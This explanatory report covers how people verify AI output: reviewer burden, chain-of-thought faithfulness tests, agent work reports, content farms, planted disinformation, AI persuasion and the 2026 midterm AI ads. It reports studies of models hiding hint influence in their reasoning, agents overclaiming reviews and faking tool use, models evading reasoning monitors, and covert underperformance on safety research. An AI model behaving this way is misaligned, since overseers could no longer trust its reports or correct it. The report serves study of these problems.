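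Many reviewers seem to trust tests less when a model wrote the code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.2% said working through critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence to approve AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. For AI-written code, they also put less weight on test coverage and gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code on their own machines. These precautions are sensible, but they take up time that the tests were supposed to save.

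### The load on volunteers

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't hire more reviewers or tell staff to submit less, as a company can. These projects also get pull requests from strangers, who may never return to fix what they broke.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on how such projects are coping. Baltes and others analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI output and identified the burden of reviewing it as one of three main themes, but people who post complaints are not a representative sample. Afroz and others have stronger evidence from 294 projects. They estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without the influx of AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have rejected more because submissions got worse or because they had less time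 for strangers, and the merge rate doesn't show which.

Most projects would lose little code by turning strangers away. An older study of popular GitHub projects, also cited there, found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors but wrote under 2% of the changes. The larger loss would be future maintainers, since regular contributors usually begin with a small change. In another study, about 30% of people whose contributions were not accepted said the experience had discouraged them. A newcomer who has used AI carefully and understands the result may get the same curt rejection as someone who pasted in a model's answer.

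False bug reports can be a heavier burden than poor code, because maintainers can decline a feature they don't want but can't safely ignore a security warning. The best-known example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent about two years complaining publicly about machine-written reports of security holes that did not exist. Curl's small security team had to spend time disproving each one. People who submitted false reports lost nothing, just as a model loses nothing by guessing on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying rewards for valid reports, to remove the incentive to send in guesses.

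AI tools have also helped curl. In autumn 2025 Stenberg praised a long list of problems that the security researcher Joshua Rogers had found with their help. The list led to dozens of fixes. Rogers had picked out plausible findings before sending them, so he had already done much of the checking.

Even accurate vulnerability reports take time to deal with. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software within a few weeks, and that the bottleneck is now fixing them rather than finding them. Somebody has to write and review each fix, and a rushed one can break a program that other software depends on.

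## Whether a model's explanation can be used to check its answer

Anyone can ask a language model to give reasons for its answer. Many models also write out steps before or alongside the answer, and this stated reasoning is often called a chain of thought. Reading half a page of reasons takes a minute or two, while the ministry official would need hours to recount the bridges. Checking would be much faster if the reasons were a good guide to whether the answer is right.

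Whether a reader can use a model's explanation to check its answer depends on whether the explanation is true, whether it is faithful (meaning that it gives the actual basis for the answer) and whether it helps the reader catch errors. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose a model's answer is that 140 bridges need urgent repair, and its explanation is that the engineers' table lists 140 bridges with a condition score below 2. The table does list 140 such bridges, but the model copied the number from an old press release, so the explanation is true but unfaithful. It is still useful, because an official who knows that the rule is "2 or lower" will spot the mistake. If the model had named the press release instead, the explanation would have been faithful, but an official who trusted the press release would have accepted the wrong number.

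*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* draws a similar distinction and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Researchers usually can't tell what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

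faithfulness rate = answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 100 out of 500 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of those 100, the acknowledgment rate is 40%, because the 400 unchanged answers are excluded.

One way to test a model's explanation is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the prompt's examples influenced models' answers, though the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training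 for exploiting a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size or the amount of reasoning written. The rate also varied with the kind of hint: 79.4% for an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer. The last two kinds are closer to what comes up in ordinary use.

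These rates don't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for an acknowledgement. A second method of classifying Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons between models in the same test are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

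Readers often see only a model's final answer, while researchers can also examine its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained such words and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answer would find such words in about a third of cases, and their presence doesn't prove that the model acknowledged being influenced.

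In office work, an influence is more likely to come from a retrieved email than from a hint in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. Some of it was in the user's message and some came back from a software tool. They counted an answer as openly tailored only if the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the preference, so merely mentioning the preference was not enough. The share of answers tailored silently is then

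silent tailoring = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that say so)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those say so, 20% of all answers are silently tailored. In all 15 models, silent tailoring was more common when the preference came from a tool than from a message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling them that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

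### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Reasoning that acknowledges a misleading hint is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of an acknowledgement is only weak evidence that the answer didn't depend on one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misleading hint determined 20 answers out of 100. At Young's average rate, the reasoning would acknowledge the hint in about 14 of them. Of the 86 answers without an acknowledgement, 6 would still depend on the hint, so a reader who sees no acknowledgement can lower the estimated chance that an answer depends on it from 20% to about 7%. At the 25% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance would fall only to about 16%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports the same conclusion from Anthropic's study, that reading a model's reasoning can flag unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out.

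The test also uses questions that a model may be able to answer without writing anything down. *One Faithful Pass* describes evidence that written steps shape the answer more when a problem needs more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. A model probably depends on its written intermediate results when it multiplies two long numbers, but may not need written steps to pick a familiar fact from four options.

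A reader can also check some steps without knowing whether they caused the answer. If the reasoning contains a valid proof, the theorem is true even if the model guessed it first. Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't check the steps and has to judge whether the model reached its answer in a sensible way.

Even then, the reasoning may add little to what can be learned from the answer alone. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. It scored a tailored case above an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning raised this figure by at most 2 percentage points, and by no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool.

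A model's stated reasoning may also become less useful for checking its answers. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says its Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though not by design. OpenAI has also found that Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to.

### What explanations do to readers

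Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who mostly couldn't check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The last column below subtracts the second from the first, so a higher number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

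| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so that rise is about four more mistakes and could easily be chance.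 The seven-point fall with two-sided arguments could also be chance, so they are promising but unproven.

No explanation made people good at the task. With the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their sense of whether an explanation helped was also unreliable. They said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments after the fact.

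Palod and colleagues designed their test around a 2024 paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argued that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, and that they help mainly when they make the answer easy to verify. The two factors of 8,051 in the earlier example make the answer easy to verify. A paragraph about why a bridge needs urgent repair is much less useful to someone who can't inspect the bridge.

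Source material can make an answer easier to verify. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each one, people chose between using the verdict and doing more research, with up to five minutes to decide. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. (The earlier result about people feeling more confident when an AI system's certainty was high comes from this same experiment.)

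People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This was a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.50), with correctness accounting for half of the variation that the other factors did not explain. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, right or wrong.

People read less when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. This is a medium-sized effect, about 0.6 standard deviations. People reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. Those who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less.

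Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence. Warren and colleagues credit that access for people's success, but measuring how many wrong verdicts the documents helped people reject would require a comparison group without them. The results better support the idea that people check evidence more often when it is convenient. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas all but three of the 208 people in this experiment opened at least one document. The official would be more likely to check a figure if the relevant table appeared beside it than if a footnote pointed to a ninety-page file.

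### When the reader sees only a report of the work

The official can at least compare a summary with the document it summarises. When an agent works alone for several hours, the person who set the task may see only its closing report. That report explains what the agent did, so it can be checked against the agent's records.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a payments program before release or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the model received at least one line unique to that file, and they planted defects to see what the reviews missed.

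| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4 |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8 |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0 |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2 |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, the report was misleading because it made a false claim or didn't mention the unopened files. Reports that disclosed a gap came with the highest share of missed defects, partly because many of them concerned the proofs, where defects were especially hard to find, but their readers at least know there is more to check. In a separate experiment, agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the review to other agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still had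 misleading reports.

Smyth and colleagues made the collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 80.4% is not an estimate for everyday work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a closer estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported. The sessions came from developers who agreed to share logs from public projects, and companies' private work may differ.

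Few of these errors seem to involve wholly invented work. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69.3% overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check applied to the previous version. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a claim.

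Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but a reader with little time should probably check the claims of success first.

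Reports on OpenAI's newest models describe similar problems. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI dropped the release partly because the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI's safety document for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports that a model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that monitors mostly missed this.

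### What makes a record auditable

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent's claim of success should name the version of the work it refers to, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it and anything still unchecked. They have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. For the ministry's count of bridges, an auditable record would contain:

- **Sources:** the engineers' table and the manual's definition of "urgent", with page numbers and the relevant passages beside the figure.
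- **A log:** the files and pages the model opened. This could reveal that it never reached the engineers' warning about uninspected bridges, which no explanation of the number 140 would mention.
- **Intermediate results:** the names and scores of the 140 bridges. An engineer who knows of a dangerous bridge could see that it is missing.
- **Steps that someone can rerun:** the program that counted the bridges, together with the data it used.

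The log is useful because agents rarely report problems in material they have not read. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. A reviewer can therefore use a list of unopened files to decide where to look next.

The software that runs the agent should write the log, and the agent should not be able to alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool use. Even an accurate log can mislead, because a command can finish without having the intended effect.

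People also lack the capacity to check long logs. Axios reports a researcher's view that agents now generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. A complete log is still worth keeping for investigating failures, but for everyday checks, each important claim needs a link to the few lines that support it.

Rerunning the steps catches slips and invented results, but not a misread rule like the one that produced the figure of 140. To catch that, the official has to compare the rule the program used with the manual, which takes a minute if the record gives the page number.

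## How fabricated content reaches the public

A website called CitizenWatchReport published a false story that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated it, and large American social media accounts then shared it, according to NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The ministry official could have opened the engineers' chapter, but someone who scrolls past the hotel story has no source at hand to compare it with and no particular duty to look for one.

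Somebody had to write that story, publish it and get it in front of people who would believe and repeat it. Language models have made the writing almost free (a false article in the VEX-Bench tests cost about 1.5 cents), but they have done much less to get it read. Most disagreement about machine-written falsehoods is about how much the difficulty of finding readers limits the harm.

### Writing and publishing

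NewsGuard classes CitizenWatchReport as an "AI content farm". It applies this label to sites that publish a substantial amount of machine-written material, don't clearly disclose this, and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists. Detection software from Pangram Labs flags candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false alarms. By March 2026 the company had identified 3,006 such sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 a month.

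NewsGuard's count of 3,006 covers sites that hide their use of AI, whether or not they have published anything false. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, which gives it a reason to find many such sites. It has linked 358 of them, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in America and Europe.

Many of the others seem to exist to make money from advertising. In October 2025 a site named News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. The story carried advertisements for Expedia and AT&T, because software places them automatically and nobody at either company has to look at the page.

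*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) traced 18 websites to a single advertising account. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one invented author with a machine-made portrait. Together the sites hold more than 290,000 posts. At an hour per post, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 145 years to write them.

A new website has no reputation, and generated text can't give it one, so some owners take over an old web address. CGS.org, for example, belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Other owners quote an expert to seem credible.

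### Experts who do not exist

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members in two months. The technology blog Techdirt republished the full complaint, which links to the articles. One is about an Alabama family whose son is missing in Japan, and another is about a 3D model of a video game character. Neither subject has an obvious connection to digital rights. EFF tried the site's listed contacts and got no answer. On 9 June the site published a story quoting another nonexistent person, "Jared Cohen", as EFF's executive director.

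EFF can't prove that a model invented these people, but they resemble the made-up staff that the VEX-Bench articles attribute to real organisations. EFF had also complained in September 2025 about an invented "privacy advocate" named Linh Nguyen.

EFF found these cases because it monitors mentions of its name. Nobody seems to count such cases across organisations, and an invented professor at a large university could easily go unnoticed. A reader can check EFF's staff list in about a minute, but has little reason to do so for a passing quotation in a story about something else.

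Careful publications also publish fabricated content. In an *Editor's Note* (2026), the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article because an AI tool had made up quotations and attributed them to a source. The site had covered over-reliance on AI for years, and publishing the quotations broke its written policy. It retracted the article within days, whereas News-USA Today published another invented expert. Models have made it easier for both to fabricate quotations, but Ars Technica risks damaging its reputation when it publishes them.

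### How much of the web models write

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of text from language models. The estimates below also count different things. The first three use Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
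| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites consisting mostly of machine-written prose, archived January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| NewsGuard | News-like sites that hide their use of AI, March 2026 | 3,006 sites |

The 10% comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay. Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT, so the researchers also looked at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of those showed signs of AI writing or editing. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology for the essay. These pages aren't a random selection, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

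*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 33% of English-only pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both studies used the same archive and shared a detector. Part of the difference arises because the 2026 paper excludes pages with very little text. About 58% of the archive's pages are long enough to be included, so even if these included every page Pew flagged, Pew's figure would rise only to about 17%.

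The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from how each team handled detector errors. Pew reported the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected the totals for missed text and false alarms. They used documents of known origin to estimate how often detectors miss machine-written text, and pages archived before 2022 to estimate how often detectors give false alarms. The correction is sensible, but its accuracy depends on how closely the test documents resemble the machine-written text now on the web.

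AI-text detectors are much better at measuring trends than at judging a single page. Pew ran 62,370 pages through a second detector, which agreed with the first on 96% of them. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, a page flagged by one had only about a 60% chance of being flagged by the other.

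He and Govindan reduced such errors by judging whole sites. They ran a free detector on 15 pages from each site and classified the site from the spread of scores, which wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites in tests. But after the website builder Wix updated its AI tool in September 2026, the method recognised none of 67 test sites made with the updated tool. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector from Pangram recognised all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector.

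The measured share of mostly machine-written sites fell from 25.0% in the first half of 2025 to 20.9% in 2026. The free detector misses the newest models, which probably explains the fall.

None of these figures measures falsehood, since they also count text that misleads nobody, such as a model-written description of a plumber's services. A study by Dolezal and colleagues looked for harm more directly. Its abstract, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), reports no statistically significant evidence that more AI text lowers the web's factual accuracy. That doesn't prove accuracy has held up, but it is a good reason not to assume that machine-written text is false.

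### Search results and feeds

Most machine-written pages are on sites few people visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many other well-connected domains link to them. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the roughly 900 domains in the most central group, so a count of pages overstates how much machine-written text they would see.

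People also reach obscure pages through search engines. The researchers He and Govindan searched Bing in 2025 for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles. For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. How-to questions are an obvious target for content farms, so searches for news may give different results. Still, the finding shows that people can come across these sites while looking for ordinary advice, such as how to fix a leaking tap.

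It is harder for a publisher to reach people through social media feeds, because an account needs followers before many people see its posts. The hotel story reached Americans through Russian state media and accounts that already had large audiences. Its publisher would have needed those audiences even if a model had written the story in seconds.

### Stories planted for chatbots

A false story can also reach people who never see the site that published it, if a chatbot finds it and repeats it in an answer. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

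NewsGuard's test was hard because it used claims NewsGuard already knew the network had spread, and some prompts imitated a person who wanted to produce propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots different questions and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to the network's sites. These references appeared mostly when little else had been written on a subject. The researchers' explanation is that chatbots use whatever exists when reliable sources are scarce.

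If that is right, publishing a million articles about a well-covered subject achieves little, while a few dozen about an obscure one may be enough. A later NewsGuard comparison is consistent with this. Leading chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin, where state-sponsored content dominates the web, and 24% of the time in English. But the models may just be worse at rejecting false claims in Mandarin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supply of state-sponsored content.

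Repetition can also make a false claim look well supported. If twenty websites copy one false article, a chatbot that searches for confirmation may find twenty apparent sources. Its answer can then end up on a new page, which later models may find in a search or learn from in training. A person who checks the claim has to trace it back to the first article, which takes far more work than copying the article.

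### Experiments on persuasion

Machine-written propaganda can change what people say they believe, at least when researchers show it to them. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) gave 8,221 Americans either no article, a real propaganda article or one written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as the original, so its advantage was that it cost less to produce.

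A chatbot can also answer objections, which an article can't. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The models argued for a position, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers used automated checks to rate 466,769 factual claims the models made.

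Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked mainly by getting the model to put more information into the conversation, and both made it less accurate. For the most persuasive combination, the researchers estimated an average shift of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 9 for a typical setup. The share of inaccurate claims rose from about 16% to 30%.

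This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded readers. A model pushed to produce facts quickly may run out of true ones, while readers respond to the number of facts and can't tell which are wrong. An accurate argument with as many facts might have worked just as well. Still, a campaign that optimises a chatbot only for persuasion could spread falsehoods without intending to.

*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots on voters before elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were closer to 10 points. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

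Conversation can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In all these experiments, however, people had agreed to read or talk for the researchers, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

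### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated advertisements on a large scale. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

The figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. The group explains in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that it finds the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own student coders, then uses a tracking firm's estimates of what sponsors spent. It calls the total an undercount because viewers often can't tell that an editor used AI. Conspicuous deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) are easier to find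 than retouched backgrounds, so they are probably overrepresented.

The multiple of 3,000 is dramatic mainly because the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in 2024. By May 2026 it had identified about $20 million. That was about 1% of total spending, which was then near $2 billion, according to the title of the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

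UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* puts the number of ads at nearly 300, an average of over $600,000 each. Most of that money presumably paid for showing the ads, which AI doesn't make cheaper. But production costs have fallen. One ad maker quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

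Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by 11 October the Wesleyan group had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which had no disclaimer. That percentage measures disclosure and is weak evidence of whether the videos are honest. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), written by the Wesleyan researchers and published in Salon, describes uses ranging from fake politicians to small visual improvements.

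| Advertisement | What AI was used for | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Keating's, for Oklahoma governor | Not specified | Yes |
| Front Line Action's, against Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan | A scene with cards reading "Death to America" and a fabricated family photo | Yes |
| Senate Leadership Fund's, against Jon Ossoff in Georgia | Ossoff having beauty treatments at a salon | No |
| Ken Paxton's, against James Talarico in Texas | Controversial statements by a fake Talarico | For three seconds |

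The advertisement against El-Sayed carried a label but still showed a fake family photograph. Few viewers would mistake the salon scene for news footage, though Ossoff demanded its removal. Other clips mixed truth and fabrication more closely. PolitiFact found that some showed a fake Talarico reading posts the real Talarico had written. A viewer who looked up the posts would find them and might conclude that the video was real too.

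There is no good measurement of how these advertisements affected votes. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties said the advertisements had not been decisive or memorable. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, and many of those candidates lost. Paxton's supporters ran an advertisement showing his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won that primary. His campaign and supporters also made several deepfakes of Talarico, his opponent in the general election, and Talarico won.

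Results like these can't settle the question either way. An advertisement that gains a candidate one percentage point is effective, but a candidate who was five points behind will still lose. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show the advertisement in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere. A New York University centre suggests that such advertisements probably work better for raising money or mobilising supporters than for changing how people vote, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). They may even harm their sponsors. In a survey cited in the same article, 95% of respondents considered it unacceptable to show an opponent saying something they never said, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports growing evidence of a backlash.

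### Whether more supply means more belief

The midterms fit Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that people's demand for misinformation and their limited attention matter more than how much of it exists. The internet already held far more falsehoods than anyone could read. Most people see few of them because they get their news from established outlets, and a small minority who distrust those outlets account for most of the misinformation that gets read.

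Suppose someone reads 200 news items a month from their usual sources, and four are false. If the number of false articles on the web triples but none of the new ones reaches those sources, this person still reads four false items a month. Sceptics argue that better fakes wouldn't change much either, because crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them.

Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, found that viral falsehoods about vote counting and mail-in ballots in the 2024 American election relied largely on old methods, such as plain text and real images taken out of context. AI images mostly illustrated stories that were already spreading, such as the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

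So far, the evidence suggests that tailoring a message to each reader makes little difference. Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. People often reply to sceptics that models can do this tailoring, which campaigns could never afford to do by hand. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told NHPR to expect advertisements aimed at individuals based on their online behaviour. Interactive argument is the more serious possibility, if people come to discuss politics with chatbots they already use for other things.

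Critics also worry that large numbers of false stories will overwhelm fact-checkers, as in the earlier example of the ministry's briefings. The sceptics can answer that fact-checkers only need to examine the few stories that many people see. But to check those stories before they spread, fact-checkers have to guess which ones will, and this gets harder with 300 to 500 new content farms appearing every month. If they wait, the correction may miss most of the people who saw the original.

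The sceptical argument is weakest for search engines and chatbots because it assumes that people choose their sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about a little-known politician or a leaking tap chooses the question but not the sources. Where reliable sources haven't written an answer, additional fabricated content can determine what the person reads. For news articles and political advertisements, which have to compete for attention, the evidence so far mostly supports the sceptics.

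### The liar's dividend

Fabricated content can do harm even if nobody believes it, because it gives people an excuse to deny what is real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in their article *Deep Fakes* (2019). In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated.

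Suppose that 100 embarrassing recordings of politicians circulate in a year and 95 are genuine. A politician who calls one of them fake is probably lying. If people use cheap tools to add 90 more fakes, only half of the recordings are genuine, and the same denial is as likely to be true as false. The evidence against a guilty politician hasn't changed, but a voter who knows nothing else about the recording now has much less reason to trust it.

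Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a denial of this kind from the politician. The denial increased support when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was rare, so denials may now work better against video.

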